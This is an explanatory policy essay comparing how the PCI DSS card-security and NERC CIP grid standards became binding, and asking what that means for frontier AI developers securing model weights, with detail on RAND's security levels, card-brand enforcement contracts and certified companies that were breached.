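# Industry-written security standards that became binding: PCI DSS, NERC CIP and frontier AI

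## The two standards, and what frontier developers would need to protect

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, sets rules for protecting the data on payment cards. The Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, or NERC CIP, set rules for protecting the computers and control rooms that run North America's high-voltage electricity grid. Industry bodies wrote both, and both are binding, although a document written by private companies has no force of its own and can usually be ignored with little consequence. According to Manatt's *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, a law firm's guide, a business that breaks the card rules can face penalties from the card companies and lose the ability to take cards at all. A US power company that breaks the grid rules violates federal law.

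Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now face the question of how industry rules become binding. They hold files that criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and some developers want to write common security rules.

### The card standard

Five card brands (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write and maintain PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1, the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), covers any organization that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any other whose systems could affect the security of that data. Even a shop whose web server only controls how a payment page appears must meet some requirements, and a shop that hands its payments to an outside firm is still responsible for making sure the firm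 protects the data.

PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, ranging from network controls to staff policy. Some of the detailed rules specify what card data a merchant may store. Once the bank has authorized a payment, the merchant must not keep the card verification code (the short security number printed on the card), even in encrypted form. It may keep the long card number only as far as it needs to, and must make the stored number unreadable, for example with strong encryption. Every organization in scope also needs a plan for responding to a breach.

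The council's text leaves the decision about who must comply to the organizations that run compliance programs, such as the brands and the acquirers (the banks that give merchants access to the card networks). TrustNet, a company that sells compliance services, also notes that the council does not enforce the standard directly. *ICYMI*, from the law firm McDermott, explains that the obligation starts with the brands and reaches the merchant through a chain of contracts. Where a requirement conflicts with a country's law, the law takes precedence.

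### The grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the electricity industry's own body for reliability rules, and the CIP standards are its rules on cyber and physical security. They apply to companies that generate bulk power or move it over the high-voltage network. Their main purpose is to keep the power on, with confidential data a secondary concern, so they focus on the systems an attacker could use to shut down a generator or cut off a control room's view of the grid. CIP-004, for instance, requires a company to check seven years of criminal history before it lets someone work unescorted around its more important control systems. CIP-007 requires it to review new security patches for such systems at least every 35 days.

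For decades NERC's reliability rules were voluntary. After the 2003 blackout, Congress added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which makes a NERC standard mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC approved the CIP standards on January 18, 2008, and in the same order directed NERC to make significant changes to them. The industry therefore writes the standards, but a federal agency can require it to revise them.

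### Three questions inside the word "binding"

Here, a standard is binding if a company that ignores it faces a penalty, loses service or breaks the law, regardless of who wrote it. The word "binding" conflates three questions that are easier to consider separately: who writes the standard, who can enforce it, and who pays when security fails anyway.

| | PCI DSS | NERC CIP |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A council that the five card brands founded | NERC, the industry's reliability body |
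| Who can compel obedience | The card brands, through the acquirers | NERC and FERC, under federal law |
| Who pays when security fails | Banks that issued the cards, and merchants through fines and claims | Customers who lose power, as well as the power companies |

The same five card companies are behind both the writing of PCI DSS and the requirement to follow it. They have their own reasons to care about security, since fraud costs the banks in their networks money and damages public trust in cards. The electricity industry writes NERC CIP and the state makes it mandatory, but many of the people who would suffer most from a grid failure have no part in either process.

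*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of compliance systems by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), helps explain why the payment card and electricity industries wanted common rules. Both have many companies whose poor security can harm others. One careless utility can destabilize its neighbors, and one careless processor can leak card numbers that banks everywhere have to deal with. Careful companies therefore have a selfish interest in making careless ones improve their security.

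The same study describes a second reason for having rules, which applies when a security failure would hurt outsiders more than the company that suffers it. The owner of a chemical plant near a town, for example, may spend an amount on security that makes sense for the owner but is far too little for the town. Mitch and colleagues treat the grid as a weak-link case and reserve this second reason for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but both reasons surely apply to the grid to some degree. A long blackout affects hospitals and households that have no say in a utility's security budget.

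A standard can be binding without protecting anything, and none of this shows which of the two systems produces better security. Mitch and colleagues examined both, along with several government programs, and found too little public data on how secure the covered companies are to draw firm conclusions about which approach works best.

### What frontier developers hold

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to users, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise needed to build a leading model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023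 models. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only its basic structure, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power for each use, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off a user. None of that works on a copy in someone else's hands, and there is no way to call the copy back. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and print a new card. At least one leading model had already leaked irreversibly by 2024, and RAND counted a second case as arguable. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose, in which case there is nothing left to guard.)

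When weights are stolen, the developer loses its investment, but the worst harm may fall on third parties, such as the targets of a cyberattack that the stolen model helps to carry out. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like a chemical plant than a shop with a card reader. A developer has a real commercial reason to protect its weights, but there is no reason to expect it to pay for as much protection as the public would want.

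The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, which helps the defender because an intruder who reaches them still has to move a great deal of data out of the developer's systems. Several of the stronger defenses that RAND proposed limit the routes out and the speed of transfer.

### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and national security officials, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribery to an armed break-in. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop that class of attacker.

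| Level | Attacker | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
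| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's definitions require less assurance at higher security levels. A system at SL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, while for SL5 RAND asked only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most attacks of the class that level addresses.

RAND also described a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice done thoroughly, such as keeping weights on servers and off employees' laptops. At SL3 the developer has to assume that one of its own staff may try to steal the weights, so even authorized people work with them only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay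 on a network with no outside connection, except where a model is serving users. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously slow down a top-priority operation by a major state. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

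The attacker classes may also be going out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive hacking much more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. If one person with an AI agent can now do what used to take a small team, a table that classifies attackers by people and dollars understates what the lower-budget attackers can do. RAND has not revised the table, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the 2024 classes a month after that finding.

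### How developers use the levels in 2026

RAND offered the levels as a proposal, writing that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Two years later, the levels have become the field's common vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are harder to guard because a researcher can reveal one in conversation.

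The closest thing to a written standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the top level, including a sealed network, special enclosures within it for the model weights, and a physical cap on how much data can leave those enclosures. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The draft is not binding. It is meant to preserve the option for a developer to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. The task force started with measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because a company that waits until it needs them will be too late.

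Developers also use the levels in their own safety policies, and they adapt them freely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to a newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. RAND had put those attackers in its third class, so Google has in effect created its own level between SL2 and SL3. Google may have good engineering reasons for this, but a merchant cannot define its own level of PCI DSS compliance and expect its bank to accept it. The reviewer objects that the framework relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

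Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. When Anthropic first split these from its own plans, it argued partly that one company might be unable to reach the strongest protections alone, citing RAND's assessment of SL5. This argument for acting together follows the same weak-link logic as in the card and electricity industries, except that a frontier developer's rivals gain time and customers if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

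### Rules for whom, and through whom

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the plan on September 15, 2026. Their model is FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. A government agency supervises FINRA, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to go ahead without government oversight.

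That would settle who writes the standard but not who enforces it. Mitch and colleagues sketched an industry consortium that certifies AI developers, and they rated the likelihood of compliance as medium-low because a developer that stayed out would risk little more than its reputation. The card brands could withhold something businesses needed more, and an act of Congress eventually made NERC's standards enforceable. Could a consortium of frontier developers write security rules that bind its own members, and if so, would the state enforce them, or would a gatekeeper, meaning a supplier or customer the developers cannot do without?

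## How card companies bind merchants by contract

PCI DSS replaced several competing sets of rules. Visa announced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001, according to a history by the payment processor Worldpay. Mastercard started its Site Data Protection program in 2001, and the other card brands followed with their own. A shop that took several kinds of card had to satisfy several programs with much the same purpose, which O'Reilly's guidebook *PCI DSS* describes as a heavy burden.

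Visa and Mastercard then merged their requirements, and version 1.0 of PCI DSS came out in December 2004. Much of it seems to have come from Visa, since Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance* traces all twelve main requirements to Visa's programs. The standard had no organization of its own until September 7, 2006, when the five brands announced the PCI Security Standards Council, along with version 1.1. In its founding press release, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), the council promised lower costs through common audit procedures and a single approval process for assessors, the private firms that judge whether a company complies.

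### One standard, five enforcers

The 2006 release left each brand responsible for its own compliance program, and both Visa's *Security Standards* and Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describe the same arrangement. InfoLawGroup's *The Legal Implications, Risks and Problems of the PCI Data Security Standard*, a law firm's article from the time of version 1.1, lists deadlines, paperwork, the procedure after a breach and penalties as matters the brands kept under their own control. A merchant that accepts all five brands' cards is therefore subject to five compliance programs based on the same standard.

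The contracts largely explain why each card brand enforces the standard itself. The PCI Security Standards Council doesn't process payments, so it has no service to withdraw from a merchant that ignores it. Visa and Mastercard can each shut a merchant out of their own network, but not the other's. A single enforcement office would have needed every brand to hand over its power to penalize and expel merchants.

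Separate enforcement also left nobody clearly in charge of interpreting the rules. In the InfoLawGroup article, a lawyer describes trying to find out whether a merchant could meet one requirement with a service provider's letter promising to comply later. An assessor had said that the council or the brands had approved this in writing, but couldn't produce the document. The council refused to answer and referred the lawyer to the brands. Discover, JCB and Mastercard never replied, American Express left the matter to each merchant's assessor, and Visa gave a partial answer and then stopped responding. That is one lawyer's experience. The PCI Security Standards Council later published answers to common questions, such as *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012), but merchants had nowhere to get a ruling they could rely on in court.

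### The chain, link by link

The contracts follow the path of the money, which Kjos (2007) describes in *The Merchant-Acquiring Side of the Payment Card Industry*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The merchant sends the day's sales to its acquirer, which passes them through the card network to the banks that issued the cards. Those banks send the money back the same way, minus fees, and the acquirer credits the merchant, typically one to three days after the sale. The acquirer therefore handles the merchant's money before the merchant does, which matters when there is a penalty to collect.

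Visa's rulebook (2024) binds the banks that join its network. An acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, must make sure that each of its merchants with access to card data complies with PCI DSS, and must certify this when Visa asks. It may accept transactions only from merchants with which it has a valid agreement. Visa does not sign that agreement but dictates some of its terms. The merchant must promise, among other things, to follow Visa's rules on risk management. The agreement must also set out who is liable for failures, allow the acquirer or Visa to inspect, and give Visa the right to limit or end the arrangement.

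If Visa bans a merchant, the acquirer must end the agreement by the date Visa sets or risk a penalty. Visa can also put conditions on an acquirer whose business looks unsafe, such as stopping it from signing up new merchants or making it pledge collateral. In a separate document on acceptance risk, Visa says that under its rules the acquirer is responsible for overseeing its merchants and for any losses they incur.

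Cannon and McCormack, in *The Currency of Progress?*, quote the merchant agreement that the bank Wells Fargo was using in about 2009, which they thought typical. The merchant agreed to comply with all the card brands' rules and accepted that the brands or the bank might fine it for poor data security. It also agreed to cover the bank's liabilities arising from the merchant's card sales, and let the bank deduct any penalty from the proceeds of those sales without having to send a bill or go to court.

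Many merchants pay other companies to process or store card data. According to InfoLawGroup, such a company typically owes no duty to the card brands, and its obligation to follow PCI DSS comes from its contract with the merchant. Version 1.1 of the standard therefore required merchants to put that obligation in writing. A merchant that left it out could fail its own assessment and be unable to make the provider improve. The brands also impose requirements on these companies through the banks. Before an outside firm starts handling card data for a merchant, Visa requires the merchant's acquirer to register the firm. Mastercard expects registered providers to prove their compliance every year.

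| Party | Signs with | Can demand | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard | Acquirers | Proof that merchants comply; removal of a merchant | Fee income and public trust in its cards |
| Acquirer | The brand and each merchant | Compliance reports, inspections, repayment of penalties | Penalties it can't recover; freedom to sign up merchants |
| Merchant | Its acquirer and its service providers | A written commitment to PCI DSS from providers | Part of its card takings; the ability to take cards |
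| Service provider | The merchant | Payment for its work | Its customers, and money if the contract makes it liable |

A merchant usually has no contract with Visa or Mastercard. American Express and Discover were exceptions when Kjos wrote, because they dealt with merchants directly and did the acquirer's job themselves. Visa formally penalizes only the bank, so it forbids the bank from telling a merchant that Visa has penalized the merchant. Whatever the bank then recovers from the merchant is between the two of them.

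### A retailer with seven million Visa transactions

All merchants must comply with PCI DSS, but the proof they must give depends on their level, which the card brands set by the number of transactions a merchant processes in a year. The thresholds below come from *What is my data security compliance level*, a help page from the payment company Zum Rails, and the duties come from Visa's *PCI DSS compliance*.

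| Visa level | Visa transactions a year | Yearly proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | A full assessment report and a signed attestation |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | A self-assessment questionnaire and an attestation |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | A self-assessment questionnaire and an attestation |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in total | A questionnaire, or another check that the acquirer chooses |

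A retailer with seven million Visa transactions a year belongs in Level 1. Visa counts transactions across the whole company, though it may leave out independently owned franchises, so the retailer can't drop a level by counting each shop separately. Every year it must file the full report and the attestation, a formal declaration of the result. An outside assessor writes the report, or the retailer's own staff can if a company officer signs it. The Singapore version of Visa's *Data security compliance* also requires a network scan every quarter.

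The same retailer is also in Mastercard's top level, however few Mastercard payments it takes, because Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* includes any merchant that meets Visa's Level 1 criteria. The retailer sends its documents to its acquirer, since Mastercard won't accept them directly from a merchant. The acquirer reports the retailer's status to Mastercard twice a year.

If the retailer files nothing, Visa first notifies the acquirer, asks for a plan to fix the problem and sets a deadline. If the deadline passes, Visa starts charging the acquirer, which takes the money out of the retailer's card receipts or absorbs the cost if the retailer can't pay. Kjos reported penalties in 2007 of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each merchant that missed the compliance deadline. Visa's current rulebook has a separate penalty schedule for data security. Under its general schedule for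 breaches of core rules, penalties rise every month until somebody fixes the problem.

Only the acquirer can appeal. It must do so within 30 days, bring new evidence that no violation occurred, and pay a $5,000 fee, which is refunded if it wins. Visa decides the appeal, and its decision is final nearly everywhere. As a last resort, Visa can ban the retailer from its network, and the acquirer must then drop the retailer. Visa may impose a ban for any reason it deems appropriate, and its rules give the example of activity that repeatedly causes an acquirer to break them. Mastercard has its own escalating fines for the same missing report.

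By a rough calculation, the monthly penalty matters more to the acquirer than to the retailer. If the average sale is $50, the retailer takes $350 million a year through Visa. A penalty of $25,000 a month is $300,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of those sales. By Kjos's figures, acquirers kept about 0.14 percent of the card sales of merchants in that size range, which here would be $490,000 a year. If the acquirer couldn't pass the penalty on, it would lose more than half of what it earns from the retailer, which gives it a strong reason to keep asking for the report.

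### Why the chain holds

A merchant that dislikes Visa's security rules gains nothing by switching to Mastercard, which enforces the same standard and copies Visa's merchant levels. Most merchants also can't do without cards. Morriss and Korosec (2005), in *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context*, put the share of purchases made with payment cards at 6 percent in 1984 and 32 percent in 2002. Most American grocery stores didn't take cards in 1990. Kjos found that by 2003 cards accounted for more than 60 percent of grocery store sales. An online shop would find it even harder to do without them. Cannon and McCormack, who argue the merchants' side, say there is "no practical alternative" to accepting Visa and Mastercard, and on these figures they are right about most retailers.

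Fraud gave the card companies a reason to use their power over merchants. Under Visa's rules, the bank that issued a card must generally reduce the cardholder's liability for unauthorized payments to zero, so some of the cost of a leak falls on the issuing banks. When Visa and Mastercard wrote PCI DSS in 2004, banks owned both companies, so the businesses losing money to fraud also owned the businesses making the rules. The system was already in place by the time Mastercard became publicly traded in 2006 and Visa announced the same plan later that year. Cannon and McCormack object that the card companies themselves suffer no damage when a merchant breaks the rules, since the issuing banks bear the loss and have separate ways to recover it. That is a fair point about Visa and Mastercard as they are now, but it overlooks who owned them when they wrote the standard.

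The brands also had few banks to supervise. According to Kjos, the ten largest acquirers handled about half of US sales on Visa and Mastercard cards in 1989 and 88 percent in 2006. Visa could press a handful of acquirers and leave them to deal with millions of shops. Competition among acquirers might have weakened that pressure. About 1.4 million merchants a year were changing acquirers, mostly for a better price, and some might also have looked for a lenient bank. The brands limited that risk by placing the same duties on every acquirer. Visa also requires acquirers to use a database of terminated merchants, which should make it harder for a merchant dropped by one bank to sign up with another.

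Merchants were still slow to comply. In July 2007, more than two and a half years after version 1.0, only 40 percent of the largest merchants had shown Visa that they complied. American Banker's *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data* later reported that all of the roughly 1,252 US merchants with more than a million Visa transactions a year had confirmed that they weren't storing prohibited data, a much narrower test than full compliance. Deadlines and penalties probably helped, but these figures don't show how much of the progress came from fear of a breach instead.

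The contracts bind small merchants much less tightly. There are millions of them, and Kjos reported that acquirers had trouble even tracking their compliance, let alone enforcing it. Mastercard no longer requires merchants in its two lowest levels to prove compliance and asks only for evidence that the acquirer has a program to manage the risk. American Banker reported that about half of Visa transactions went through Level 1 merchants, so a card brand can cover much of the card data by concentrating on a few hundred companies. An acquirer can also hold a small merchant to Level 1 requirements if the merchant looks risky or has already leaked data, according to UBC Finance, the finance office of a Canadian university that takes card payments.

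### The merchants' objection

Retailers pay for most of this security work, and many resent how little say they had in it. Cannon and McCormack, a lawyer and a payments consultant, argue that Visa and Mastercard act as "prosecutor, judge, and jury" under rules that no merchant ever signs. They add that the acquirer, the only party whose contract would let it push back, has little incentive to do so because it can pass the penalties on. They also doubt that the penalties are lawful, since American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a party instead of compensating for a loss.

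Legal scholars have viewed the card companies more favorably. Morriss and Korosec study private ordering, in which businesses make and enforce rules among themselves without going to court. They describe the contracts among banks, merchants and card networks as private legal systems that rest mainly on reputation, and they admire how these systems settle disputes over individual purchases. If a customer denies having made a payment, the banks exchange specified documents by fixed deadlines, and people without legal training usually decide the case within weeks. The longest cases take about five months, while a lawsuit over the same sum could last years and cost more than the purchase. Morriss and Korosec believe the card systems do this without sacrificing fairness, and they recommend them as a model for the courts.

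Their argument doesn't apply well to security rules. When a customer disputes the price of a jacket, Visa stands between two banks, each with a customer to defend, and has little stake in who wins. In a PCI DSS case, Visa requires the merchant to comply, decides whether it has done so, sets the penalty and hears the appeal, to which the merchant isn't a party. Reputation also matters less, because the system depends on the bank's access to the merchant's money and on the threat of expulsion. The contracts may be just as efficient here, but most of the features that made them fair to shoppers and shops are missing.

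The brands answer the complaint about consent by pointing to the council. In its founding release, the council invited merchants to join, comment on drafts before publication, and elect or serve on a board of advisors, but it didn't offer them a vote on the text. Merchants with a vote would probably have favored cheaper rules, because they don't bear all the losses when card numbers leak. The brands had the opposite bias, because they chose the requirements and other companies paid to meet them.

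Merchants also complain that they had to pay to guard data exposed by an older card design, although banks and card brands decide what kind of card to issue. A magnetic stripe carries the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies that data from a shop's computers can make a working duplicate. A chip card can generate a new security code for each payment, which makes stolen records far less useful for counterfeiting. Cannon and McCormack report in a footnote that the card companies have responded in part by claiming that some of the fees merchants pay go toward fraud detection built into the network. If so, merchants are helping to pay for the network's defenses as well as their own. The brands also describe security as a duty for everyone who handles card data, a position that Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) repeats.

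The card brands have partly conceded this point by waiving the yearly proof of compliance for some merchants. Visa waives it for a US merchant if at least 75 percent of its transactions go through chip terminals or use other approved technology that protects the card number. Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) offers a similar exemption. The retailer with seven million transactions might therefore not have to send Visa an annual report if it had the right terminals, but it would still have to comply with PCI DSS. Chips don't protect card numbers that customers type into a website, so online shops need a different safeguard, such as replacing the number with a substitute code.

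## How card-security compliance is checked, and why certified companies were breached

The card brands and acquirers judge a merchant's security mostly from documents the merchant sends them. Those documents come from three kinds of check: an on-site assessment, a questionnaire and a scan over the internet. The merchant arranges each check and pays any outside firm involved.

### Assessor, questionnaire and scan

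The on-site assessment is for the largest merchants. An assessor from a firm approved by the PCI council checks how the company has configured its networks and databases, examines its software patches and interviews its employees (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*). This is the only check in which an outsider looks inside the company, and the assessor looks at only a sample. Verizon, which sells these assessments, wrote in a report quoted by the trade publication Digital Transactions that a pass proves compliance only "at that moment, for the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked."

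Assessors also have to use judgment. A company with a legitimate reason for not meeting a requirement as written may use a substitute measure, called a compensating control. About a quarter of the companies in Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* used at least one in 2023.

Most smaller merchants assess their own compliance with a multiple-choice questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues examined the longest version, for merchants that store or process card data. Of its 340 questions, 271 concerned company policies or what the merchant's software can do, and no outsider can check those answers automatically. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69. The acquirer therefore has to trust the merchant on about nine answers in ten. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying on the form, though a merchant that lies may be fined later if its systems are breached.

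For the quarterly scan, the merchant hires a company from another of the council's lists, which had 97 names in April 2019. The company's software remotely probes the merchant's public servers for known flaws. The merchant must fix any flaw that scores 4 or more on a standard ten-point severity scale, along with any other that PCI DSS requires it to fix. A scan can't show how the merchant stores card numbers or whether it locks the server room. Most online shops are too small to need an on-site assessment, so they need only the questionnaire and the scan.

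### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, a US company that processed card payments for merchants, disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had been in its payment system. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), a post on the news site DataBreaches.net, quotes Heartland's statement that it had held PCI DSS certification for five years running, most recently from April 2008, and that the intrusion into the payment system began in May 2008. The thieves stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and the retailer Hannaford combined, according to a court document cited in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*. RBS WorldPay, another processor that was breached, told Electronic Payments International that it had received its compliance report in June 2008.

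Visa took Heartland off its public list of compliant companies and put it on probation. Heartland then passed a new assessment, and Visa restored it to the list on May 4, 2009, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009). While Heartland was off the list, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the card standards. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) reported that the committee was dissatisfied and that members suggested Congress might legislate. Representative Yvette Clarke said the standards weren't worthless, but called it a myth that complying with them was enough to keep a company secure.

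The retailer Target was also breached after being certified. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that its systems had been "certified as compliant" in September 2013, Digital Transactions reported. The attack came that November and December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the losses at about 40 million card numbers, plus names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a figure of up to 110 million customers, which seems to add the two groups together. Rahaman and colleagues blame insecure practices in Target's internal networks, which the quarterly scan of public servers doesn't cover.

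### The card brands' explanation

Visa responded that Heartland had stopped complying. At a Visa security summit, the executive Ellen Richey said the breach should never have happened. According to *Visa security summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*, another DataBreaches.net post, Richey accepted that the company had validated its compliance but blamed a "lack of ongoing vigilance" in maintaining it. Verizon claimed more broadly in 2017 that, in all the card breaches it had investigated, no company was fully compliant when the breach happened.

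Heartland maintained that nothing significant had changed in its system between the April certification and the May intrusion. Banks that relied on the certification were badly served whether Heartland fell out of compliance within weeks of passing its annual check, as Visa's position implied, or the assessor missed something in April, as Heartland's implied.

Verizon's claim also has a logical flaw, because it considers only companies that were breached. Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know whether certified companies are breached less often than uncertified ones. Suppose thieves break into 20 of 1,000 certified companies and 20 of 1,000 uncertified ones, and investigators find at least one unmet requirement at all 40. Verizon could correctly say that no breached company was compliant, even though certified companies were breached as often as uncertified ones.

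Investigators will nearly always find an unmet requirement, since PCI DSS contains hundreds of detailed tests and the thieves must have got in somehow. Verizon offered better evidence in the same 2017 release. Breached companies had lower compliance on ten of the twelve main requirements, which suggests that following the rules does help. Some of the difference may arise because an investigator who knows about a break-in has more reason to keep looking than an assessor on an annual visit. The comparison also concerns whether companies followed the standard, not whether they had a certificate. Visa may well have been right about the value of the standard, but banks could learn little from a company's certificate about whether it was meeting that standard.

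### Thirty-five planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested how much the scans miss. They built a mock online shop based on software that real merchants use and planted 35 security flaws in it. Six of these, such as storing the card verification code, could not be detected from outside and were included to show the limits of scanning. A scanner could detect the other 29, and the council's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those before it can pass.

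The researchers then ordered scans as ordinary customers would. They tested six services, four from the council's approved list and two unlisted services that also sold PCI scans. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning company required, and they repeated this until the shop passed. They did not name the companies because some contracts forbade publishing test results.

| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
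|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's equipment, so the experiment compared five distinct systems. One customer could therefore pay six times as much as another for the same scan. The $250 service left fewer flaws in place than the $2,995 one.

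Some of the misses are excusable, because SQL injection flaws are hard to find from outside. These flaws let an attacker enter database commands through a login form, and none of the six scanners detected either of the two planted in the shop. The shop's logs show between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanner, so the scanners did probe it. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better. One found one of the two flaws, and the other three found neither.

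Passing a shop after detecting a serious flaw is harder to excuse. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The council's guidelines treat that as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Five of the six broke the guidelines by not requiring fixes for problems they had found. No scanner objected to the shop's login and registration pages sending customers' details without encryption.

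In May 2019 the team checked 1,203 real shops with its own tool, which ran only the 17 tests that wouldn't disturb a working website. It found at least one must-fix flaw at 86 percent of them, and two or more at 43 percent. The most common flaw, found at 63 percent of the shops, was a missing integrity check on scripts, the small programs that many web pages load from other companies. The check stops a browser from running a script that somebody has altered. The researchers rated this flaw a medium risk, since an attacker would first have to tamper with the script. More serious problems were less common. Fourteen percent of the shops failed to force an encrypted connection for sensitive information, and 9 percent ran remote-login software with known holes. The 86 percent figure is therefore not the share of shops that an attacker could easily have broken into. Rahaman and colleagues assumed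 that most of these shops had passed a scan, because acquirers demand one, but they didn't see the certificates.

These results are more than seven years old. The council told the researchers that it had passed their paper to the companies that run its test sites for scanners. It also said that it keeps changing its tests so that scanning companies can't learn them, and that it warns or removes companies after feedback from their customers. Relying on customer feedback seems optimistic, because a merchant that passes too easily has little reason to complain.

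The rules on scripts have changed more clearly. In 2018 attackers inserted code into an airline's website and captured data from 380,000 transactions, a case that Stephen Ward describes in an appendix to Verizon's 2024 report. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS requires merchants to list, authorize and monitor the scripts on their payment pages, and Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks* gives March 31, 2025 as the deadline for the new requirements. Ward's company, Source Defense, which sells tools for controlling scripts, counted 51,968 of them on the payment pages of about 7,000 sites. The new rule addresses the most common flaw in the 2019 survey, but it makes merchants do the work and doesn't require scanning companies to fail anyone for the flaws those companies used to let through.

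### How many companies stay compliant

Companies often pass an assessment and then fall out of compliance, as Visa said Heartland did. Verizon collects reports from interim assessments, which take place several months before the annual one, and counts the companies that have every applicable control in place. Nearly all the companies assessed had passed an earlier annual assessment.

| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
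|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

Compliance was even lower in the years before this series begins. Digital Transactions reported that the share failing the interim check fell from 92.5 percent to 88.9 and then 80 percent over those years. Compliance therefore rose steeply until 2016 and has mostly fallen since. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to the work of moving to version 4.0.

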